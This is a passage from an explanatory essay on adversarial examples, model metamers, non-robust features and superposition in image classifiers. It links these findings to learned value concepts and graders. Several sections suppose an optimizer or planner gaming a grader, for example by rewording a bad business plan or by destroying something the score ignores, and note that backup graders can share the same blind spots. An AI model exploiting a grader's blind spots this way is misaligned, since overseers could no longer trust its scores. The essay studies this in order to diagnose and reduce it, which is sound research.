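Efforts to reduce oversensitivity can make excessive invariance worse. Adversarial training trains a model on the worst small changes a search can find, and "small" is usually defined by a limit on how far pixel values may move. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show that this definition can be a poor match for what people see. They replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, and separately added random noise of the same total size to the original. The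 noise was imperceptible, but a model that ignores every change of that size must also ignore the pineapple.

A better measure of distance would solve this problem, but one that always agrees with people is provably as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label a new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled one.

To test the trade-off, they altered images of digits, 100 at a time, so that people would read a different digit. For each image, their program found a training image of another digit that nearly matched the original after small shifts and rotations, then changed the original to look more like it. One author also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and ordinary images. When the program could change only a few pixels, typically 25, at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new digit for 55 of the 100 images.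 When it could change every pixel by up to 0.4, raters reached that level of agreement on 37 of 100. The hand-made changes with the same 0.4 limit succeeded 88% of the time.

| Classifier | Few pixels changed | Each pixel moved by up to 0.3 | Each pixel moved by up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Generative model of Schott and colleagues | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Adversarial training, limit of 0.3 per pixel | 56% | 0% | 16% |
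| Adversarial training, limit on total change | 27% | 5% | 19% |

*How often each classifier gave the new label that people gave, on digits whose label had changed for people, from Tramèr and colleagues.*

The ordinary network's labels matched people's most often in every column. The generative model that had resisted fooling images well did much worse. Some of the changes were larger than those the defended models had trained for, but the changes behind the 0% result were not, since that model had learned to keep its label under exactly such changes.

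Another digit classifier came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its label. It kept the original label on 96% of the program's 100 altered digits, but agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof was correct, but it was based on the assumption that the right answer never changes within the limit. Digits are a special case because models can tolerate such large changes to them. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off on photographs once models become as resistant to changes there.

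### Model metamers

In the study of vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's activity at one stage while it processed a photograph, then adjusted a noise image over 24,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. Each stage receives only what the previous one passes on, so a match at one stage carries through to the label.

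The experiments used 400 photographs from 16 everyday categories. About 20 people per experiment saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose a category. They usually recognized metamers that matched an early stage of the network. For metamers that matched the last stages of ten standard networks, recognition fell close to chance (about 6%), and many of the pictures looked like noise. The short display can't explain this drop, because people recognized roughly 89% of the ordinary photographs.

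Networks that recognize spoken words gave the same result, as did image networks trained without labels, so the loss function that Jacobsen and colleagues blame can't be the whole explanation. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognizable, though never as recognizable as photographs. This doesn't contradict the digit results, which concern small changes to a picture, because metamers can differ from the original by any amount. Adversarial training can remove some of the invariances that metamers reveal while making the model ignore more of the small changes that matter.

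Other networks also mostly failed to recognize a standard network's late-stage metamers. Many of these invariances are therefore specific to one model, unlike the weaknesses behind adversarial examples, which networks often share.

### Moving away from the photograph

Borji found a similar failure in July 2026, publishing altered photographs that people can hardly recognize but the network labels confidently. Each step of the search keeps the network confident in the original label and, if the picture is still too close to the original, moves it further away. The pilot had five viewers, so Borji also used CLIP, a broadly trained image model that the search did not target, as a stand-in for people. At the largest distances, the network labelled 100% of the images correctly, while CLIP was right on 24% of the CIFAR-10 images and 33% of the ImageNet ones, where chance is 10%.

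The 100% is partly a result of selection, because Borji kept only images that still had their original label, but the search succeeded almost every time anyway. Comparison with random noise of the same size gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10, at a middling distance, CLIP recognized 66% of the searched images and 17% of the noisy ones. On ImageNet, at the largest distance, it recognized 33% of the searched images and 61% of the noisy ones. The search destroyed more recognizable content than noise did only on the larger ImageNet photographs. CLIP is also a network with its own blind spots, and five viewers are too few to settle whether people follow the same pattern.

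Adversarial training gave no protection. An adversarially trained network that got 45% of images right under an ordinary attack still kept the original label on every image this search produced. Two common detectors based on the network's scores flagged none of the CIFAR-10 images because the scores looked normal.

### What an indifferent value concept would permit

If a value concept is oversensitive, some trivial change makes a bad outcome score well. Excessive invariance can cause harm even when the bad outcome scores no better than the good one. If the concept ignores something people care about, an optimizer can destroy that thing without lowering the score.

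Suppose people care about two things, a and b, and value an outcome at a × b. Every training example contains equal amounts of both, so a learned concept that counts only a ranks the examples exactly as people do, and the training data provides no signal to include b. An optimizer then divides 10 units of resources between a and b. People would prefer 5 of each, which they value at 25. The optimizer puts all 10 into a, which raises the concept's score from 5 to 10 and reduces the value for people to 0.

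The loss in this example comes from competition for resources. If b had used no resources, removing it would not have raised the score, and whether it survived would have depended on where the search began and what else it changed. The metamers started as noise, and many still looked like noise at the end, while Borji required the search to move away from the photograph. Neither result shows that pursuing a high score would by itself destroy what the model ignores. In the real world, though, many things people care about take up land, energy or time that an optimizer could use for something else.

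It also wouldn't help much if the AI understood b well. Jacobsen and colleagues' network retained the information about the digit, but its label didn't depend on that information. An AI could likewise predict exactly what will happen to b and give b no weight.

A second, separately trained grader might detect some of the damage, since other networks usually fail to recognize a model's metamers. This works only if the blind spot is specific to one model. If both graders learned from examples in which a and b always went together, both could ignore b.

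## Adversarial patterns as real predictive features

A small change to an image can flip a network's label because training gave the network weights that let many tiny effects add up. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of the patterns an attack changes are real clues to the label, which people don't notice but which also hold for new photographs. Alternatively, training might produce such weights by mistake, for instance by fitting accidents in a limited set of photographs, and then better training should get rid of them.

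### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. It could measure how furry the animal in a picture is, or something that nobody has a word for. Suppose there are two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and f has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over natural data. Then f is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

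where E means the average over natural data. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so a useful feature tends to point to the right label.

An attacker may add a change δ to the input, chosen from a set Δ of allowed changes. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if

E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A robust feature still correlates positively with the correct label after the worst allowed change to every input. A useful, non-robust feature correlates positively with the label on unchanged inputs, but the worst allowed changes make that correlation negative.

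If a feature f is always +1 or −1 and matches the label y in 80% of pictures, the average of y · f(x) is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the allowed changes can move f by 0.1, the worst-case average is 0.5 and the feature is robust. If they can move it by 1, the worst-case average is −0.4 and the feature is non-robust. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on which changes are allowed, and researchers usually allow only changes that people don't notice.

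An ordinary loss function does not include Δ. The loss falls whenever the classifier uses a feature that correlates with the label, so it does not favor ears and tails over an equally predictive pattern that people cannot see.

### Ten thousand weak clues

Features that each barely predict a label can predict it reliably when combined. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) analyzes a simple model of this. In an example with 10,000 features, each feature is normally distributed with a variance of 1 and a mean of +0.03 when the label is +1 and −0.03 when the label is −1. The features are independent of one another given the label.

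The sign of a single feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 features leaves the center at +0.03 or −0.03 but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01 (1/√10,000). The center is now three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

Now an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label. A center of +0.03 becomes −0.03, so the sign of the average is right only 0.13% of the time. The shift is tiny compared with the ordinary spread of any one feature.

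Tsipras and colleagues also include one robust feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. A shift of 0.06 can't change the feature's sign.

| What the classifier uses | Right before the shift | Right after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Average of the 10,000 weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| The robust feature alone | 95% | 95% |
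| Everything, weighed by Bayes' rule | 99.95% | 0.6% |

The last row is the most accurate classifier possible on natural data. The robust feature contributes log-odds of 2.94 and the weak features together contribute about 18, so the classifier's prediction nearly always matches the weak features when the two disagree. Under attack, the weak features contribute about −18, which is too much for the robust feature to offset. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with error rate δ on the natural data has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack, so a classifier that is right 99% of the time on natural data can be right at most 19% of the time under attack.

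A shortage of data does not cause this. More examples would only improve the estimate of each 0.03, and the classifier in the last row already uses the exact distributions.

Ilyas and colleagues give a more general account for data that follow bell curves, in which the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. People measure a change by how far the individual values move, while a classifier fitted to the data in effect compares the change with how much the data normally vary in that direction. In the example, each feature moves by 6% of its own standard deviation, but their average moves by six of its own. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total amount of variation, such a classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in every direction.

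### Rebuilding the training data

A toy model can't show that real photographs contain such features. To test whether they do, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training pictures so that mainly one kind of feature still correlated with the labels. They then trained new networks on the altered pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs.

For the robust set, they first put a ResNet-50 through adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The network's second-to-last layer turns a picture x into a list of numbers, g(x), and the last layer computes the label scores from that list alone. For each training photograph x, they then

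1. picked another training photograph at random, whatever its label,
2. adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until its list of numbers was as close as possible to g(x), and
3. stored the result under the label of x.

The new picture matches x in the features that the robust network uses. Its other features should stay roughly as they were in the original photograph, which was chosen at random without regard to the label. Feather and colleagues later made metamers in much the same way.

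The non-robust set came from the same procedure, with g taken from an ordinary network. These pictures still looked more like the randomly chosen photograph than like x, so a picture that people would call a ship might be labeled "frog".

| Training | Ordinary photographs | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original set | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original set | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
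| Ordinary training, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

*Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test photographs, from Ilyas and colleagues. The size of an attack is the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. Spread evenly, a size of 0.5 moves each value by about 2.3 of 256 brightness steps.*

The network in the third row was trained normally, without attacked images, yet it resisted attacks far better than the network in the first row. Ordinary training therefore doesn't always produce a fragile network, and the data matter too. However, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that the robust set still contains non-robust features. They repeated the experiment with a stronger attack, which could change every pixel value by 8/255. Under this attack, an adversarially trained network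 was right 61.6% of the time, and one trained normally on the robust set was right only 2.0% of the time.

The last row is stranger because the network learned from pictures that mostly seemed to have the wrong labels, yet it still labelled 87.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. Networks of other designs gave the same results, which is evidence against the idea that the altered pictures somehow encode the first network's weights. Accuracy fell to 45.6% when the procedure began from random noise instead of photographs, possibly because the resulting pictures were too unlike photographs.

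### Learning from wrong labels

The two relabelled sets are a more direct test because they use ordinary adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues chose a new label for each training photograph and searched for a small change that made an ordinary network give it that label. On CIFAR-10, the search took 100 steps and the change had a size of at most 0.5. They stored the altered picture under only the new label. For one set, they chose the new labels at random. For the other, they gave every class the label of the next class in the list, so all the dogs, for example, were labelled "frog".

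They then trained new networks on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

*Accuracy on ordinary test photographs, from Ilyas and colleagues. Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet categories into nine classes, such as dogs, birds and insects.*

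Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. On Restricted ImageNet, dogs account for 118 of the 203 original categories, so a program that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. But training on either relabelled set would not lead a network to always answer "dog", because the random labels favor no class and the fixed rule gives dogs another class's label.

In the set with the fixed rule, every picture looks mislabelled to a person. Someone who learned the ten categories from it would call every dog a frog and get every test photograph wrong. A network trained on the same set still labelled 43.7% of the unmodified test photographs correctly.

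*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains why this is evidence against the idea that the attacks only exploit defects. Suppose the original network had put a large weight on a pattern that doesn't help predict the class of real pictures. An attack could flip the network's label by adding a little of that pattern, and a new network could learn the pattern from the altered pictures. But the pattern wouldn't help the new network classify unaltered photographs, so it would fail the test. The new networks passed, so at least some of the patterns that the attack added must also occur in ordinary photographs of the attack's target class.

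Random labels break the link between what people see and the label, but an attack can restore a little of it. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a robust feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Under random labels, its average agreement with the label is 0. If the attack moves the feature by 0.1 towards the new label, the agreement rises to 0.1, and a network could learn something from that. Part of the 63.3% might therefore come from small changes to ordinary, visible features. Under the fixed rule, every cat becomes "dog" and every dog becomes "cat", so the agreement starts at −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9. A network that relied on this feature would get the test photographs wrong, so visible features can't explain the 43.7%.

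Ilyas and colleagues also found that the network trained under the fixed rule gave 16.2% of the test photographs the next class's label, as it would if it had learned from the features people see. Another 40% got other wrong labels. The visible features caused some errors, but the invisible ones had more influence on the network's answers.

A control experiment used small changes computed against an adversarially trained network, whose features such changes can barely alter. A new network trained on those pictures gave the next class's label 65.5% of the time and the correct one only 5.8% of the time. So a network does learn the visible rule when the changes carry little information about the new label. The original result also held on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where the networks scored 55% after training on random labels and 44% after training under the fixed rule.

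### The same experiments in 2026

Crawford and colleagues reproduced the experiments with all four sets. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five collections of small medical images. The new network's accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 59.2% on tissue slides with nine classes (guessing would give 11%) and 81.6% on chest X-rays with or without pneumonia (guessing would give 50%).

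Mouton and colleagues also tested the networks on blurred, compressed or otherwise degraded images. The networks trained on relabelled images did only marginally better than chance on every degraded collection except the X-rays. The accuracy of a network trained on correctly labelled tissue slides also dropped, from 88.6% to 24.9%. They think that reliance on non-robust features explains both drops. The patterns hold in the images as the hospitals recorded them, but much less so after some blurring.

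A pattern that helps on average also misleads in some cases, even when nobody is attacking. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. On 10.0% of the photographs, only the ordinary network was right, and on 4.3%, only the adversarially trained one was. They attribute the ordinary network's errors on the 4.3% to brittle patterns that happen to point to the wrong label. When they filtered out the fine detail in those photographs, the ordinary network got up to 31.8% of them right. A somewhat stronger filter cut its accuracy on the photographs that only it had classified correctly from 100% to 23.7%.

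This fits the idea of clues that are right more often than wrong, but it is weaker evidence than the relabelling. Any two networks disagree about some photographs, and when photographs are chosen because the network got all of them wrong, accuracy on them can only go up.

### What this means for a learned concept

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a classifier fooled by an adversarial example has often learned a real pattern in its data that people don't use. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes this as gradient descent being "too smart" rather than "too dumb". Training rewarded the classifier for using such patterns, whether or not people would accept them.

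More data of the same kind would not remove concept divergence that comes from real regularities, because it makes those regularities easier to learn. In the 10,000-feature example, even the ideal classifier fails. More data would average out divergence that came from accidents in a limited sample. A different kind of data could help with real regularities, because a pattern stops being useful once the training set contains enough cases where it predicts the wrong answer. But someone has to know which cases to collect, which is hard when people can't see the pattern.

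Suppose a grader learns to score business plans from people's ratings, and thousands of details of wording each correlate very slightly with good ratings. A grader that combines those details might predict ratings better than one that uses only whether the plan would work. It would also do well on new batches of ordinary plans. A planner could then raise a bad plan's score by changing only the wording.

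Another grader might not catch this, because two graders trained on separate samples of the same kind of data will both learn the same regularities. Tsipras and colleagues explain why attacks transfer between networks in the same way. If both graders give the reworded plan a high score, their agreement is poor evidence that the plan is good.

The experiments don't show that every adversarial example works this way. Engstrom and colleagues say that some can come from defects, and Crawford and colleagues found that the weakest successful attacks often exploit blind spots of a single network.

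We also can't infer much from a feature's usefulness about which input scores highest, because usefulness is an average over natural data. Changing f by 100 on one natural input in a million would change E[y · f(x)] by at most 0.0001, and changing it on inputs that never occur naturally would not affect the average. A feature could be excellent for recognizing birds in photographs and still reach its highest value on a picture of static. Robust usefulness also accounts for inputs within the allowed distance of natural ones, but the static and patterns that fooled AlexNet were very far from any photograph.

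The highest-scoring input could also be a good picture of a bird, since neither definition rules that out. The relabelling experiments can't show which is true, because they never moved a CIFAR-10 picture further than 0.5 from a real photograph.

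## Rival explanations and what each predicts

The relabelling experiments are strong evidence that some adversarial changes carry real information about the label. They don't show how many do, or why networks respond so strongly to such faint patterns. Researchers have proposed several other explanations, which differ on what would shrink concept divergence.

### Adversarial examples with nothing to learn from

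In August 2019, the online journal Distill published six comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, with their replies. In the sharpest challenge, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that exploit flaws in one classifier and nothing in the data. The method changes an image to raise the attacked network's confidence in a wrong label while keeping a group of separately trained networks on the right one. If the change contained a real clue to the wrong label, the other networks should respond to it too, so the method avoids such clues.

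New networks learn almost nothing useful from Nakkiran's kind of adversarial example. Crawford and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 in 2026. A network trained on ordinary adversarial examples classified 62.0% of unaltered photographs correctly when the new labels were random, and 33.4% when they followed the fixed relabelling rule. A network trained on Nakkiran's kind classified 11.3% and 7.8% correctly, and guessing would give 10%.

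In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result. They said they had meant only that useful features cause part of the vulnerability, so fixing a network's defects would not remove all of it. They also pointed out that the examples that failed to transfer to other networks were the ones from which new networks learned nothing, as their account predicts.

Gabriel Goh raised two other problems. The first was that visible features leaked into the randomly relabelled pictures, but this can't explain the results under the fixed rule. The second was that a feature can meet the definition of useful and non-robust even when everything useful in it is visible. An example is the sum of a visible cue that predicts the label and a fragile pattern that predicts nothing. The sum is useful on average, and an attack can reverse it. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition allows this.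 But an attack on such a feature would flip only the fragile pattern. If the networks had learned only such features, those trained under the fixed rule would have failed on ordinary photographs, which they did not.

Eric Wallace suggested that the new networks were merely copying the old one through its labels, since networks can also learn from another network's ordinary mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues replied that copying helps only if the copied features also predict the correct labels of real photographs. A mediocre network might label every green picture a frog, and a second network trained on those labels would learn to do the same, which is often correct.

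### Sorting attacks by whether they transfer

Both kinds of adversarial example exist, and Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each is. They trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random starting weights, and averaged their outputs. If an adversarial change hardly moves this average, it exploits a blind spot of the attacked network. If it moves the average about as far as swapping in a real picture of the other class would, it uses features that the networks share. In the table, a change counts as exploiting a blind spot if it moves the average less than a tenth as far as that swap would.

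| Largest change to a pixel value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

*Share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that exploited a blind spot, from Crawford and colleagues. A dash means that they gave no figure.*

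Weak attacks mostly exploit blind spots, while stronger ones rely almost entirely on features that the models share. A second model is therefore least useful for catching inputs that exploit the first when the search has the most freedom.

Blind spots are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped, rotated or recolored the pictures, about 86% of the examples built to avoid transfer went back to their correct label, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time. Sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights that still work when changed slightly, removed many of the blind spots but didn't make the shared features harder to manipulate. The average change needed to manipulate those features had a size of 0.38 with or without it, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

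Because all five networks had the same design and training, the measure can't distinguish a real regularity in photographs from a quirk that this way of training produces every time.

### Patterns that matter to one training method

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested for such quirks. They made robust and non-robust training sets in the manner of Ilyas and colleagues and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which used no labels, the network learned to match two altered versions of the same picture, to fill in hidden patches, or to remove added noise. They then used a linear classifier to predict labels from the features each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with ordinary photographs.

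On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. The gap was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Under the matching method there, robust features had a ratio of 0.775 and non-robust features had 0.074, compared with 0.645 for non-robust features under training with labels. Attacks also transferred poorly between training methods, even when the network design was the same, but they transferred well between networks of three designs, all trained with labels. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method, not "real" features.

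That conclusion is too strong. A picture in the non-robust set looks mostly like a randomly chosen photograph, with a faint clue to its label. Training without labels does little to make a network learn that clue, so a low score doesn't show that the clue fails to predict labels in ordinary photographs. The relabelling experiments show that it does predict them. Li and colleagues did establish that a network's sensitivity to these patterns depends heavily on what it was trained to do. Two graders that learn from the same pictures or texts could therefore have different weaknesses if their training goals differ.

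### Pieces of visible things

The hidden patterns may also be less alien than they look. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish two sources of non-robust features. Some might be artifacts of the dataset that have nothing to do with the object. Others, which Springer and colleagues call entangled with robust features, might be small pieces of things people see, such as the texture of a dog's nose, that look meaningless when an attack adds them on their own.

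One experiment tested for entanglement by training a network on adversarial examples, relabelled by a fixed rule so that their visible features pointed to the wrong class. The network was then tested on images in which only the features of an adversarially trained network indicated the label. If the hidden patterns were unrelated artifacts, they would not help on these images, and the visible features would push accuracy below chance. Accuracy was instead above chance, at 11.1% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10 (chance is 10%) and 21.8% to 24.4% on a nine-class version of ImageNet (chance is 11.1%).

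The CIFAR-10 margin is small, and the test pictures may have contained non-robust features. An adversarially trained network resists changes only up to some size, so it may itself rely on some non-robust features, which the procedure would copy into the pictures. Crawford and colleagues found non-robust features in a robust training set and take this as a sign that robust features are partly built out of non-robust ones. If so, no procedure will completely separate the two.

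Networks also seem to share more of the robust features than of the fragile ones. An ordinary network correctly labelled 58.3% of pictures built from another ordinary network's features, but 79.9% of those built from the features of a network trained to resist very small changes to its input. Springer and colleagues suggest that many different features predict "dog" equally well and that each network learns its own selection of them.

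A value concept with this problem would respond to pieces of what people care about. A search for inputs that score highly on it would produce those pieces without the whole, much as the 2014 search produced images with a baseball's red stitching but no baseball.

### Too many features for the space

Superposition means that a layer of a network stores more features than it has dimensions, or numbers to store them in. Each feature corresponds to a direction, and a layer has only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions, so any further features must overlap with others. If feature i is present with strength aᵢ and has direction vᵢ (of length 1), the network's reading of feature j is

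aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The second term is interference.

Suppose 1,001 features share 400 dimensions and typically overlap by 0.05. On a natural input where feature j is absent, perhaps ten other features are present at strength 1. Their overlaps with feature j have random signs and mostly cancel, so they shift the reading of feature j by about 0.16, which the network can filter out with a threshold. An attacker who moves each of the 1,000 other features by only 0.02, always in the direction that raises the reading, shifts it by 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1, so the network treats feature j as fully present. Many tiny pixel changes add up in the same way, but superposition also gives a reason for the sensitivity, because storing features this way is efficient as long as few of them occur together.

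*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in both directions. They trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. In the other direction, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

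In real networks nobody knows the true features, so Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The stronger a ResNet-18's adversarial training, the more accurately the autoencoder reconstructed its activity, which suggests less superposition. In the network's last stage, images altered by a strong attack activated 351 dictionary entries on average, compared with 126 for ordinary photographs. The reconstruction result is indirect evidence, though, because a robust network might simply encode less detail, which would also make its activity easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness.

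*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) provides the best causal evidence. Its toy network receives evidence for each of k classes, compresses it into m numbers and must identify the class with the most evidence. The correct answer is easy to recompute after any change to the input. The theory predicts that the most effective attack changes the evidence for each class in proportion to how much that class's direction in the compressed space overlaps with the difference between the wrong class's direction and the right one's. The changes found by gradient search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score about 0. When m equalled k and the network had no need to compress, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

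The toy network also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. When the pieces of evidence occurred independently, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Pairing up the evidence raised this to 33%. A pattern of co-occurrence across all the classes made every network arrange its features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

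Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the labels. An attack that turns a truck into a car also shifts the scores for horse and ship, and the superposition theory predicts these side effects from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes and 0.16 when it had ten. Some attacks still succeeded in the wider version, so interference in that layer can't be the only cause. The researchers say only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and that an attack will use whichever weakness needs the smallest change.

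If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should always reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it doesn't. They also used sparse autoencoders, and worked out each feature's share pᵢ of the layer's total activity. The number of effective features is then

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one of the four has 97% of the activity and the others 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition.

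Adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features on two-class tasks and reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep layers, but the rise disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. Bereska and colleagues infer that networks with spare capacity become robust by adding features, while those without it do so by dropping some.

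This result rules out the simple claim that robustness always means less superposition. It does less damage to Stevinson and colleagues' account, in which vulnerability depends on which features overlap, not just how many. It may not contradict Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 result either, because they used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and the same network could well be short of capacity there. Both results rely on autoencoders, whose feature counts change with their settings, so neither is firm.

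### Rare errors that are always close by

Another explanation relies on the geometry of high-dimensional data, whatever features the network learns. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which a network must classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3 and are in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet a search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

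These errors are on the sphere itself, so they are inputs that the data could have contained. They can be both very rare and close to almost everything because of how area is distributed in many dimensions. Nearly all of a 500-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever way the equator is drawn. The best way to keep errors far from other points is to gather them in a cap around one pole, but even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, where most points are. Gilmer and colleagues prove that, for any model, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

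Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where μ is the error rate, n the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With n = 500, an error rate of 1 in 100 allows an average distance of 0.10, and a rate of 1 in a million allows 0.21. Reducing errors ten-thousandfold only doubles the distance. Three different network designs all came close to this limit.

Adversarial examples on the spheres are avoidable, at least in principle. A simple network that computes a weighted sum of squares solved the task perfectly with unlimited data. Trained on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 weights were outside the correct range. The errors in the weights average out on a typical point, but an adversarial search targets points where they don't. When Gilmer and colleagues started this network at a perfect solution and kept training it,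 its average loss improved, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. Ordinary training can therefore move a model away from a correct concept. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method, based on distances between data points, that produces a nearly perfect classifier on the spheres from a modest amount of data.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to real pictures. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends the geometric argument to images, but such results hold only if each class is spread widely enough through the space, and handwritten digits vary mostly along a few directions. For digits, Gilmer and colleagues built an artificial set of errors that covered 1% of the data and lay at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Geometry didn't require those errors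 to be so close, so something else about the network must explain why they were.

### What each account predicts for a value concept

The table shows what each explanation would predict for a grader that has learned what people consider good, assuming the same causes operate in it. The entries are inferences from the image experiments, since nobody has run these comparisons on a value concept.

| Cause of the divergence | More data of the same kind | More capacity | Several models together | A different training goal | Shared by separately trained models? |
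|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real but non-robust features | No help | No help | Little help | Helps if it penalizes fragile patterns | Yes |
| Blind spots of one network | Probably helps | Unclear | Helps | Helps, as sharpness-aware training did | No |
| Shortcuts of a training method | No help | Little help | Helps if the methods differ | Changes which shortcuts the model learns | Only within a method |
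| Pieces of visible features | No help | Unclear | Helps somewhat | Helps, but may remove useful pieces | Partly |
| Superposition | Little help | Helps if the model uses it to reduce overlap | Helps if the models arrange features differently | Helps if it penalizes harmful overlap | Yes, if the data have strong co-occurrence patterns |
| High-dimensional geometry | Helps slowly, by reducing errors | Helps only by reducing errors | Helps only by reducing errors | Helps only by reducing errors | All have errors nearby, but not necessarily the same ones |

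The explanations can all be partly true, and a search will use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit. For small changes to CIFAR-10 pictures, the transfer measurements favor shared features once the attacker has a moderate budget. Model metamers, which can lie far from any photograph, suggest features specific to one network, because other networks mostly fail to recognize them. An optimizer that can move far from natural inputs might therefore run into divergences that networks share or ones specific to a single network.

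A developer could test which explanation fits a particular grader by searching for inputs that it scores highly, then scoring them with two other graders, one trained in the same way on fresh data and one trained with a different goal. If only the original grader gives high scores, the problem is a blind spot in that grader, and averaging several graders should help. If the similarly trained grader also gives high scores but the other doesn't, the cause is probably the training method. If all three give high scores, people would still have to judge the inputs, because the inputs might be good or the graders might all have learned the same wrong pattern.

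## Can training remove the divergence?

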